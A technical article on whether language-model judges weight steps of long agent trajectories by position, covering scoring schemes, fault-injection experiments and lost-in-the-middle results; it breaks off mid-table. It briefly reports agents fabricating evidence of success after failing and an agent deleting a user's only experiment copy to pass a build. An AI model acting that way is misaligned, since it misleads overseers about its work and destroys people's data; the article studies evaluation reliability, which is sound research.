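# Serial-position effects when language models judge long agent trajectories

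## What does a judge do with a long trajectory, and what would a serial-position effect look like?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as clicking through a website, searching files or running code. It looks at the result of each action and acts again until it decides that it has finished. The ordered record of one run (the task, each action, each observation and the final message) is called a trajectory, or episode. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes trajectories growing from tens of steps to hundreds among agents that operate a computer through its screen.

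The older way to decide whether such a run went well is a program that checks for a fixed outcome, but it rejects a good deal of valid work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared these programs with expert reviewers of web agents and found that the programs recognised only 56% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. An agent could name the right national park and still fail because it answered in a full sentence. So developers often give the record of the run to a second language model, the judge, which returns a score, a verdict or a preference. Judges make mistakes too. In the 2025 comparison, about three in ten of the runs that the most precise judge passed were failures, and Wan and colleagues' newer judge still gets about one in four wrong on the same benchmark.

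People who hear a list of words remember its beginning and end better than its middle. If a judge treats a long trajectory similarly, the grade it gives will depend on where in the run a mistake happened as well as how bad the mistake was. That would be a serial-position effect, a change in an item's recall or influence caused by its position in the sequence rather than its content.

### A ten-step run and the ways to score it

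In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent puts the right box in the cart and stops there, but the judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o) marks the purchase as completed. The run below is an invented extension of that task, in which the user also wants the cereal delivered to the office.

| Step | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
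| 1 | Open the "Cereals" category | 48 products |
| 2 | Sort by price, lowest first | The list reorders |
| 3 | Open the cheapest product | Plain oats, no character on the box |
| 4 | Open the next cheapest | A cartoon bear on the box, $2.49 |
| 5 | Add it to the cart and go to checkout | Delivery address: home, with a link to change it |
| 6 | Continue without changing the address | Payment page |
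| 7 | Choose the saved card | Order summary, home address |
| 8 | Apply a voucher from the user's account | The price falls to $1.99 |
| 9 | Place the order | "Thank you, your order is confirmed" |
| 10 | Closing message | "I have bought the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character, for $1.99." |

Only step 6 goes wrong. The decisive step of a failed run can mean either the step that annotators label as the cause of the failure or the step after which the run could no longer succeed. In this run they are different steps. Step 6 is the cause, but the agent could still have changed the address until it placed the order in step 9.

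The most common grade is a trajectory-level score, a single number or verdict for the whole episode. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) includes a typical prompt. The judge receives the user's request, a reference solution, every tool call with its arguments and observation, and the final response, and it returns a whole number from 0 to 10. A run that completes the task and covers every key requirement earns 9 or 10, a mostly correct run with minor omissions earns 7 or 8, and a run that gets through the main stages but is incomplete earns 4 to 6. The cereal run could fall in the 7–8 or the 4–6 band, depending on how much weight the judge gives one line about an address. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) allows only TRUE or FALSE. Neither prompt includes instructions for weighing the sixth step against the tenth.

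A judge can also compare two episodes and name the better one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of such pairs from tool-using runs of 2 to 64 turns, about 11 on average. To turn preferences into numbers, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) applies to trajectory segments. It gives each run a hidden reward r and sets the probability that a judge prefers run A to run B at

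e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A's reward is one unit higher, the judge should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training then searches for the reward function that best fits the recorded preferences.

The finest-grained option is to score each step. Wan and colleagues' judge sorts every step into one of nine classes, and a human-written rubric assigns each class a number.

Whichever kind of grade a developer wants, the judge may not see the whole run. One of the judges in Lù and colleagues' comparison gets the agent's thoughts and actions from every step but only the final state of the browser. In the cereal run, it would see the thank-you page but not the checkout page with the home address on it. Its input therefore favours the end of the run before the model has processed any of it.

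### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's model so that the actions in well-rewarded runs become more likely. When a judge scores a run, its score is the reward or a large part of it. The agent often receives a reward only once per run. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, describes the typical reward as 1 for a completed task and 0 at every earlier step, in runs of 50 to 200 steps. Working out which of those steps deserve the credit or the blame is called credit assignment.

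GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, mostly avoids the problem. It runs the agent several times on one task, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and divides by the standard deviation to get the run's advantage. If a judge gives four runs 9, 9, 6 and 4, the average is 7 and the advantages are about +0.9, +0.9, −0.5 and −1.4. Every action in a run, good or bad, then receives that run's advantage. Only differences within the group count, so a judge that scores every run too high by the same amount does no harm. But a judge that overlooks step 6 distorts the advantages, because it gives the cereal run nearly the same reward as a run that changed the address.

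Wan and colleagues train agents this way on office, browser and operating-system tasks, with eight runs to a group. Their reward for a run of n steps is

R = T + 2 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n,

where T is the trajectory-level score and the s terms are the step scores. The step scores enter as a plain average, so a bad sixth step costs exactly as much as a bad tenth one. T has no such guarantee, because it comes from a model's overall reading of the run. Averaged over six training set-ups, agents trained on this reward succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks than agents trained on the rule-based checks, which is almost three standard errors. In the one set-up where Wan and colleagues tried it both ways, adding the step scores to a continuous T raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically differ by about two points, so the direction is more believable than the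 size.

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives each step its own credit. One judge scores the whole run against a reference solution. A language model then labels each step GOOD (+1) or BAD (−1), and a step's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with the whole-run score added at the last step. In a ten-step run, the label on step 10 therefore affects the credit of every step, while the label on step 1 affects only its own. This is deliberate and reasonable, since an action cannot earn credit for what came before it. However, the step labels are not an independent check on the whole-run score, because the labelling prompt includes that score. When the score is zero or below, a step counts as GOOD only if it corrected or softened an error. Read literally, this rule makes the five blameless steps at the start of the cereal run GOOD if the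 first judge passed the run and BAD if it did not.

Other systems give the judge less of the trajectory. The judge in *Long-MDR* (2026), a training method for research agents, grades only the final answer, from 0 to 1, so earlier steps can affect the reward only through that answer or through separate penalties for behaviour such as idling. *Long-MDR* also does not divide by the standard deviation, because repeated judgments of one answer vary slightly and dividing would magnify the noise. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the judge also reads the tool results, and a plausible answer without tool evidence cannot earn the full reward. *AgentTune* (2026) uses its judge mainly for evaluation reports rather than training, on the ground that calling it for every run takes a lot of time for a small gain in signal.

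### The serial-position curve and its relatives

The study of order in memory goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who experimented on himself. In *Memory* (1885), he reported that he retained something of the order of a list as well as its syllables. He learned groups of six lists, each of sixteen syllables, and relearned them a day later in the same or a changed order. Keeping the same order saved him about 420 seconds. Taking every second syllable first and then the rest saved 152 seconds, and randomly shuffling all but the first and last syllables saved 12.

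The serial-position curve comes from free recall, in which people hear or see a list and then repeat what they can in any order. *RECAPP-XPR*, a paper on a smartphone app for memory experiments, describes the standard result as a bowed or U-shaped curve, with recall high at both ends of the list. Bennet Murdock's 1962 experiment is a classic demonstration, and Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* reports that it used 103 psychology students. Free recall measures what people can retrieve once the list is gone. A judge still has the whole trajectory in its input when it writes the grade, so a similarly shaped curve would not imply a shared mechanism.

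Primacy is extra influence of the first items in a sequence. The cereal run opens competently, with the right category and a sensible sort, and a judge with a primacy effect would let that opening raise the grade more than equally competent work at step 7. Recency is extra influence of the last items. A judge with a recency effect would give extra weight to the order confirmation and the closing message, both of which look fine.

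"Lost in the middle" is the tendency of language models to use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end. The name comes from experiments on documents, not trajectories. A judge with this weakness might overlook the address in steps 5 to 7.

Under the peak-end rule, people judge an episode by its most intense moment and its last moment instead of by its sum or average. The evidence includes an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water. A judge that followed the rule would grade the cereal run on the wrong address in step 6 and the polite message in step 10. This pattern often occurs with duration neglect, which means giving little or no weight to how long an episode lasted. If the agent had opened thirty more product pages before it found the bear, a judge with complete duration neglect would have returned the same grade.

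### A weighted sum as a model of the judge

These patterns become easier to compare in a simple model. Give each step t a quality qₜ between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), and suppose that the judge's score is

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ, where the weights w average 1.

The position weight wₜ is how much the score changes when quality changes by a fixed amount only at step t. With ten steps, S ranges from 0 to 10, and dividing it by n puts runs of different lengths on the same scale. The table shows how five possible judges would score a run with nine perfect steps and one worthless step, depending on where the worthless step falls.

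| Judge | Weights for steps 1 to 10 | Fault at step 1 | Fault at step 6 | Fault at step 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 1 throughout | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Front-heavy (primacy) | 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Back-heavy (recency) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| U-shaped (lost in the middle) | 2.0, 1.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4, 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
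| Peak-end | 5 on the worst step, 5 on the last, 0 elsewhere | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The U-shaped and peak-end judges both resemble patterns in human psychology, but they score the cereal run very differently. The U-shaped judge gives it the highest score of the five, 9.7, because the fault falls where its weights are lowest. The peak-end judge gives it the lowest score, because half its weight goes to the worst step, wherever that step occurs. A severe fault in the middle of a run is therefore a good way to tell the two apart, although the peak-end judge fits awkwardly in a model of position weights.

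The flat judge is a reference point, not an ideal, since it gives 9 out of 10 to a run that sent the user's cereal to the wrong address. Some rubrics depart from a flat sum on purpose. In Wang and colleagues' safety cases, the worst unsafe moment decides the label for the whole trajectory, and Zhai and colleagues' judge is supposed to give zero to any run with unexplained irrelevant or repeated steps. A sum cannot represent such rules exactly, because how much one fault lowers the score depends on what else happened in the run. The weights are best read as a local description of how much a given change to a given run moves the score.

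### Candidate-order bias is something else

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because it came first or second. This is candidate-order bias, though much of the literature confusingly calls it position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) measured it in 15 judges over more than 150,000 comparisons of answers to chat and software-development tasks, not of agent trajectories. It found that the bias was not due to chance, varied considerably between judges and tasks, and depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers but only weakly on length.

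Candidate-order bias depends on which slot a whole answer occupies, while position weight depends on where a step falls within one trajectory. Position weight can therefore distort a grade even when the judge reads a single run alone. The usual remedy for candidate-order bias, which Wang and colleagues use, is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. This does not remove position weight, because each step keeps its place within its own run. A judge that gives too little weight to the middle steps of each run will do so in both orders.

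The two effects can still be hard to separate when a judge reads two trajectories in one prompt, or a whole batch, as *AgentTune*'s ranking mode does. If a step's weight depends on its position in the whole prompt, a judge with a U-shaped bias overweights the start of the first trajectory and the end of the second. Averaging over both orders then combines a front-heavy weighting of each trajectory with a back-heavy one, and the result can look nearly flat even though neither weighting is flat.

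## How can a position effect be told apart from a sensible weighting?

Unequal position weights are a bias only if they distort what the score should measure. The cereal agent wastes a few seconds if it opens a needless product page, but if it confirms an order with the wrong address, the cereal goes to the wrong building. A judge should therefore take off more for the wrong address, even if addresses tend to come up near the end of a purchase.

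### Three targets a judge might track

The simplest target for a judge to predict is the final outcome, scored 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it did not. A step then deserves weight if it changed the outcome or shows what the outcome was. Early steps often cause the result and late steps often reveal it, so a good judge of outcomes could rely on either end of a run. It could also rely on the middle, as in the cereal run, where the evidence is the home address on the screen in steps 5 to 7 and the thank-you page at step 9 adds nothing.

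A developer who wants clean work throughout will prefer to sum the quality of the steps, so equal weights are correct. Safety reviewers often care about the worst violation instead, in which case all the weight goes to the worst step, wherever it falls in the trajectory.

The choice of weighting can reverse a grade. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The build passed its check, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A judge that scores only the outcome gives this run full marks. A judge that averages the quality of the steps takes off about 3% for one bad step in thirty, and a judge that scores by the worst violation gives it zero.

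| Target | Weights it implies | Effect of moving the same fault to another step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final outcome | Each step's effect on the chance of success, plus what it reveals about the result | The score follows the harm, which may vary along the run |
| Sum of step qualities | 1 at every step | None |
| Worst violation | Everything on the worst step | None |

Adding another equally bad fault separates the sum from the worst violation. The sum falls again and the worst-violation score stays where it was.

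Some evaluators deliberately weight turns unequally, but they differ on which turns should count more. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for spoken-style and multi-turn dialogue, gives early turns more weight because they have an outsized influence on how people perceive an interaction. *SKG-Eval* (2026), another conversation evaluator, gives recent turns more weight. In a 20-turn conversation, the last turn counts 6.7 times as much as the first. *SKG-Eval* also adds a bonus for an upward trend, which is so strong at the published settings that a better answer in any of the first seven turns lowers the total, because a good start flattens the trend. Users of the metric probably don't expect this, but they can check it because the formula is public. A language model that returns one number for a whole run has no such formula, so researchers have to infer its weights by experiment.

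### Where agent runs go wrong

Coding agents tend to make their decisive errors early, well before any visible sign of trouble. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied seven models under three agent frameworks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people independently read each full record and settled the labels. The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the typical run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed at step 2 without printing anything, and the agent built a website in the wrong place, with no error message until step 23.

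The end of a run can also mislead a judge, because in 26% of the failed runs the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually after the run could no longer succeed. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. A judge scoring outcomes should therefore not penalize an early error that a later step repairs, but a judge scoring step quality should still count it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in teams of agents that answer research questions. In 88 failed runs, the median point at which the fault entered was 18% of the way through, and the median distance from that point to the symptom was 67% of the run. A language model did all the annotation, and no human checked its consistency. But the collection included human labels of the decisive step. The step the model marked as the fault's origin matched the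 label in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11.

Errors fall in different places in other kinds of work. On airline and retail tasks, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the labelled decisive step comes, on average, between 84% and 100% of the way through, so a rule that always names the last step does well. In failed runs of research agents, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that first errors clustered at both the beginning and the end.

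These studies count how often errors occur at each point in a run, but they don't measure how much harm an error does there. Early errors could be frequent but do little harm.

Some definitions of the critical error also favour early steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting that step, and letting the rest of the run unfold correctly, would have turned failure into success. It defines the critical error as the earliest decisive one. Read literally, this rule will almost always pick the first error, because the run would succeed if everything after that correction went perfectly.

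### Measuring the harm itself

The effect of an error is better measured against how the agent itself would have continued than against a perfect continuation. *AndroidFlux* (2026) examined 312 episodes in which a phone-operating agent had made an error. Returning the agent to the moment before the error and letting it try again raised success by 8.76 percentage points when the error came early and by 3.41 points when it came late. Longer tasks leave room for more steps before an error, but the pattern held among short, medium and long tasks alike. However, the gain depends both on how much the error reduced the chance of success and on how likely the agent was to avoid it the second time.

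Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the cost more directly. They took failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the exact state of its computer after chosen steps, and let the agent carry on from each state many times with the steps it had left. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the chance of success after step t. The harm done at step t is the drop

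Δₜ = V(t−1) − V(t).

The drops in the chance of success over a run add up to the chance at the start minus the final result, which is 0 for a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cereal agent starts with a 70% chance of success and has 80% after step 5. Skipping the address at step 6 cuts this to 30% rather than zero, because the agent may still notice the mistake on the order summary. Two more steps without noticing bring it to 20%, and placing the order at step 9 brings it to zero. The drops are −10, 50, 10 and 20 points, which sum to 70. Step 6 does most of the harm, but step 9 does some too, so a judge of outcomes would be right to put weight on both.

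The measurement takes a lot of compute and works only for tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Shen and colleagues needed 331 continuations per run to cover 47 failed runs. Of their 150 software tasks, the agent solved 77 on all eight attempts and 28 on none, and only 21 fell in the middle band of success rates that they used.

They then asked four language-model judges to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall, and only 7 of 162 labels named the decisive step. They also probed 10 cases labeled by a human annotator and found no drop in 5 of them. With 16 continuations on either side of a step, the standard error of a drop can reach 18 percentage points, so some of these labels may mark small but real losses. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the agent's chance of success fell at the steps annotators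 mark as errors.

### Moving one fault through a run

To find a judge's weights, an experimenter can insert the same fault at different steps of a correct run and compare the judgment of each faulty copy with that of the original. If the judge returns numbers, the position weight at step t is the original's score minus the score of the copy with the fault at t, divided by the fault's size. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), which tests methods for locating errors, describes a procedure that could be used to place the faults. Its generator picks a step uniformly at random in a run on a school maths problem and instructs the agent to fail there. This produced 1,200 failed runs for each of two multi-agent frameworks, sorted by whether the error fell in the first, middle or final third.

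In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) put wrong steps before or after a correct chain of medical reasoning and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, grade the result on several dimensions. The chains scored 0.540 with the wrong steps first and 0.477 with the wrong steps last. The chains were short and, unlike agent runs, contained no tool calls.

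The 0.06 gap in grades looks like a recency effect, but Zhu and colleagues note that it could also arise if wrong steps at the end spoil the conclusion. Part of the grade depends on whether the conclusion matches the reference answer and follows from the reasoning. The grade also passes through a steep S-shaped function that stretches differences near the middle of the scale by up to 2.5 times, so the gap before that stretching may be nearer 0.025.

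Length also complicates the comparison, because adding wrong steps makes a run longer. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges by degrading a correct trajectory. One degradation cuts the run off at its midpoint and another pads it with extra steps, so a judge could be reacting to length in either case. The effect of length may be large. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) quotes an earlier analysis, which it did not rerun, of three judges on web-agent runs. The judges passed 84–88% of the truly successful runs in the shortest third but only 18–48% in the longest. Longer runs may differ in other ways, such as difficulty, but a study that pools runs of all lengths and calls step 5 early and step 40 late will mix this decline into its position curve. Comparing copies of the same run avoids the problem. If the fault is an inserted step, the control should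 have a harmless step inserted at the same point.

A fault's severity is hard to hold constant when the fault is moved to a different step. An agent that chooses the wrong cereal at step 4 can undo the mistake at checkout, but the same choice just before payment is much worse. The best faults to use are equally bad at any step, such as a redundant search or a rude remark to the user. But they are the least interesting for testing a judge of outcomes, because they seldom change the result.

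A fault's position can also differ from the position of the evidence for it. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compared clean and perturbed runs of scientific agents and found that a perturbation can lie dormant for several turns, until the agent reuses the affected information. If a fault at turn 3 first shows at turn 7, catching it depends on attention to turn 7 and on the separate skill of tracing a symptom to its source.

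Psychologists who study memory for lists separate position from content by shuffling the items, so that each word appears at every position. The steps of an agent run can't be shuffled because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent cannot pay before it has filled the cart. The experimenter has to keep the steps in order, move the fault, and decide whether to change the steps that follow it. Keeping the later steps unchanged isolates the effect of position but can produce an incoherent record, in which an agent that opened the wrong page still buys the right box. Letting the agent continue from the fault keeps the record coherent, but an early fault then has more steps in which to cause further errors. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. The run with the early fault would therefore contain more errors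 than the run with the late one, and even a judge that weighted every step equally would give it a lower score.

### Why recall misleads, and what a clean parent fixes

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built an experiment around clean parents, on actual tool-using trajectories. The setting is a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A fixed script does the job correctly in six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. An injector makes one change to the script and runs it again, so the observations come from the simulated desk. There are six kinds of fault, with 50 examples of each:

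- looking up the order again instead of reading the policy (step 3)
- requesting the policy for an invented product code (step 3)
- refunding without the eligibility check (step 4)
- stopping before the job is done (step 4)
- refunding the wrong amount (step 5)
- adding an invented promise to the final reply (step 6)

With 100 clean runs, this makes 400 trajectories whose labels are exact by construction.

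Fault detectors are usually measured by recall, the share of faulty runs that they flag. One of Mohammadi's judges, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the faults leave that reply unchanged, word for word, so this judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% of the runs with either fault at step 3, 74% of those with the skipped check at step 4 and 76% of those with the wrong refund at step 5. A plot of these figures against position would look like a strong recency effect, even though the judge was not given the steps.

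This happens because the judge also flags clean runs, more often in some situations than in others. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean cases where the agent rightly escalated because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The faults at step 3 can occur in any type of case, but the skipped check and the wrong amount occur only where a refund is due, and there the judge flags most clean replies too.

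Paired discrimination removes this background rate. It is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. For the four invisible faults it is exactly zero. Mohammadi compared five judges:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B model, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
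| 14B model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Majority of three such step checks | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| 8B model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |

The 8B model (Llama 3.1) has the highest recall in the table, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Recall is also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later on newer software, its recall on the four invisible faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although its input had not changed. The judge's paired discrimination was zero both times.

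Sorting the faults more finely does not solve the problem. Mohammadi separated loud faults, which lead to the wrong refund or a missed escalation, from silent ones, which leave the outcome unchanged. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the loud faults and 45% of the silent ones. After subtracting the flag rates for the clean parents, the differences were +0.39 and +0.05, and all of that came from the two faults that change the reply.

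The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it was shown. When the 14B model saw every step but was asked only whether the reply was good, it scored +0.69 on the faults that leave the reply unchanged, compared with +1.00 when it was told to check each step. Prompt wording can therefore change how a judge weights the steps, so a position profile describes a model and prompt together.

The experiment does not yield a position curve, because each kind of fault occurs at one fixed step and the effects of position and kind cannot be separated. The step-checking judge caught every fault at steps 3 and 5, all the skipped checks and 96% of the early stops at step 4, and only 18% of the invented promises at step 6. The low rate at step 6 could therefore reflect the kind of fault rather than neglect of the ending, since the invented promise is the only fault that requires checking the reply's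 wording against the record. Detection depended heavily on that wording. The judge caught a promised voucher 8 times out of 8 and the other three promises once in 42. Six steps are also too few to have much of a middle.

Natural failures may be harder to catch than injected ones. When Mohammadi let a model work through 60 cases itself, the automatic checks found 13 failures, all of them early stops. A step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops.

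When verdicts are only pass or fail, paired discrimination can understate how much weight a judge gives a fault. If the judge already flags 76% of the clean parents, a fault can raise that rate by at most 24 percentage points, however much weight it gets. Measuring how the weight varies by position therefore requires graded scores, or clean parents that the judge nearly always passes.

### Changing only the ending, and regression

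The invented promise is an example of a different method, which keeps the steps and changes the ending. Because the steps are the same and the length of the run is almost constant, any change in the score must come from the ending. In Mohammadi's data the score changed only slightly, by +0.16 for the reply-only judge and +0.18 for the step-checking judge.

This method has two weaknesses. First, a new ending may contradict the steps before it, and the judge may react to the contradiction. This happens easily, as in Mohammadi's wrong-amount faults, where the reply still states the correct amount although the record shows a larger refund. That mismatch gives a judge that reads the steps an additional clue. A real model in the same job, by contrast, stated the amount it had actually refunded in 20 of 20 replies. Second, if the outcome is the target, an ending that changes the result should change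 the score. The informative swap therefore changes only how the result is presented, for instance by replacing a plain closing message with a triumphant one.

Regression does not require edited runs. The analyst collects a score for each step and for the whole episode, then fits the weights that best predict the episode score from the step scores. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) applied this method to human raters, who scored each turn of a chat and then the whole conversation. Later turns tended to have larger coefficients, which the paper describes as a possible recency bias.

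Regression is easy to run, but it gives the weakest evidence of bias of the three methods. The later turns may have mattered more to the raters' experience. A rater who is warming to a chatbot may also score its last turns generously, so that the overall impression shapes the turn scores. In agent runs, errors also cluster, as Rahman and colleagues found. If steps 7 and 8 are nearly always both right or both wrong, the regression can estimate their combined weight but cannot reliably divide it between them. Placing faults at random would break up these clusters, but it would also create the artificial records that regression was meant to avoid.

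### A worked profile

Suppose an experimenter has done all this well and finds that the same fault lowers the judge's score by 1.5 points in the first fifth of a run, 0.5 points anywhere in the middle three fifths, and 2.0 points in the last fifth. These invented weights form a textbook serial-position curve. In a ten-step run, the weights are 1.5 for steps 1 and 2, 0.5 for steps 3 to 8, and 2.0 for steps 9 and 10, so they average 1.

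If the fault is equally harmful everywhere, the correct weight is 1 at every position, and any departure from 1 is distortion. In that case, the judge gives the opening 1.5 times its proper weight, the middle 0.5 times and the ending 2 times.

Suppose the experimenter restarts the agent after each faulty step, as Shen and colleagues did, and finds that the fault cuts the success rate by 60 points when it occurs in the first fifth of the trajectory and by 20 points when it occurs in the middle or the last fifth.

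| Part of the run | Drop in the judge's score | Drop in success rate | Score lost per 20 points of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fifth | 1.5 | 60 points | 0.5 |
| Middle three fifths | 0.5 | 20 points | 0.5 |
| Last fifth | 2.0 | 20 points | 2.0 |

The judge now treats the opening and the middle consistently. The apparent primacy is a fair response to early errors that do a lot of harm, and the apparent neglect of the middle is a fair response to errors that do little. Only the ending is overweighted, by a factor of four relative to the rest of the run. The comparison has to be relative because points on a judge's scale have no natural conversion into points of success.

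The precision of the fourfold figure depends on how precisely harm is measured. With 100 continuations from before the late fault and 100 from after it, the 20-point drop has a 95% interval of up to about 14 points either way. Even if every other number in the table were exact, the true overweighting could be between a little over twofold and thirteenfold.

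## Do judges miss faults in the middle of a long episode?

The idea that language models lose track of the middle of a long input comes from an experiment on documents. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were only related to the question. They varied the position of the passage with the answer and recorded how often the model's reply contained a correct answer.

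The table gives the results for a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that accepts 16,000 tokens (the word pieces in which models read text).

| Passages | Answer in the first passage | Lowest accuracy in between | Answer in the last passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 50.5% | 63.7% |

With no passages, the model answered 56.0% of the questions correctly from memory, so it could do worse with the answer in the middle of a long list of passages than with none. Going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the answer was at the start and by 10.5 points when it was in the middle, but didn't lower it when the answer was at the end. The size of the drop in the middle varied a lot between models. With 20 passages, Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the answer was.

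Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler task, looking up a random identifier in a list of up to 300. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% when the identifier was in the worst position, while Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position.

Both tasks test retrieval, in which the question tells the model what to look for, but a judge has to notice faults without that help. In the cereal run, it has to notice that the office address in the user's request differs from the home address on the checkout page, and nothing in the prompt singles out addresses. A model could find any passage on request and still miss the mismatch, so a flat retrieval curve is only weak evidence that a model judges every part of a run equally well.

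### Do current models still show the dip?

The position effect has mostly disappeared in large models on the original task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with almost 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The gap was larger for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B (6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish), and for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic (6.2 points).

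The English gaps for the large models may be mostly noise. A best-to-worst gap can never be negative, so random variation will produce one even in a model with no position effect. If one answer in ten changed at random between any two positions, 500 questions would produce a gap of about 2.3 points between the best and worst of the five positions tested. Li and colleagues also found almost no position effect in models that reason at length before they answer.

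Other tasks show no dip. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's position in a list of up to ten and whether the model followed it. This makes sense if the curve depends on the task. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same short title as Liu and colleagues', attributes the U shape to training on a mixture of tasks, some needing distant information and others recent information.

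These inputs are short compared with many agent runs. Liu and colleagues' 20-passage prompts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the newer results don't settle what happens over hundreds of steps.

### Missing a fault, discounting it, and getting worse with length

A judge can grade the cereal run too high for several reasons, only some of which relate to the middle of the episode.

| Problem | What it looks like in the cereal run | How to test for it |
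| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge does not notice the fault | Its explanation never mentions the address | Ask which step, if any, went wrong |
| The judge notices the fault but discounts it | It points out the home address and still gives 9 out of 10 | Compare the score with that of a clean copy |
| The judge gets worse with length at every position | In a 60-step version it misses the address at step 3, step 30 and step 58 alike | Lengthen the run and move the fault |

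In the strict sense, "lost in the middle" means that a judge fails to notice faults more often in the middle of an episode than at the ends. A judge may also notice a fault but give it too little weight, and this discounting can vary with position too. A single score can't distinguish the two problems, because both lower the position weight, but they need different remedies. A judge that overlooks a fault at step 6 needs help finding it, while one that finds the fault and discounts it needs a stricter rubric. A judge that gets worse at every position may only need shorter inputs.

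### Errors in financial documents

Finding an unannounced error in a document is closer to judging than retrieval is. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese. GPT-4o wrote the errors, which included impossible dates, misused terms and totals that contradicted a table elsewhere, and financial experts checked them. The model under test received the whole document and a list of 15 error types, and had to quote each faulty sentence and classify the error.

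He and colleagues then divided each document into a beginning, a middle and an ending, and scored nine models on each part:

| Model | Beginning | Middle | Ending | Lowest part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | Middle |
| Qwen3-14B, no thinking | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 | Beginning |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 | Middle |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 7.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 | Middle |
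| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | Middle |
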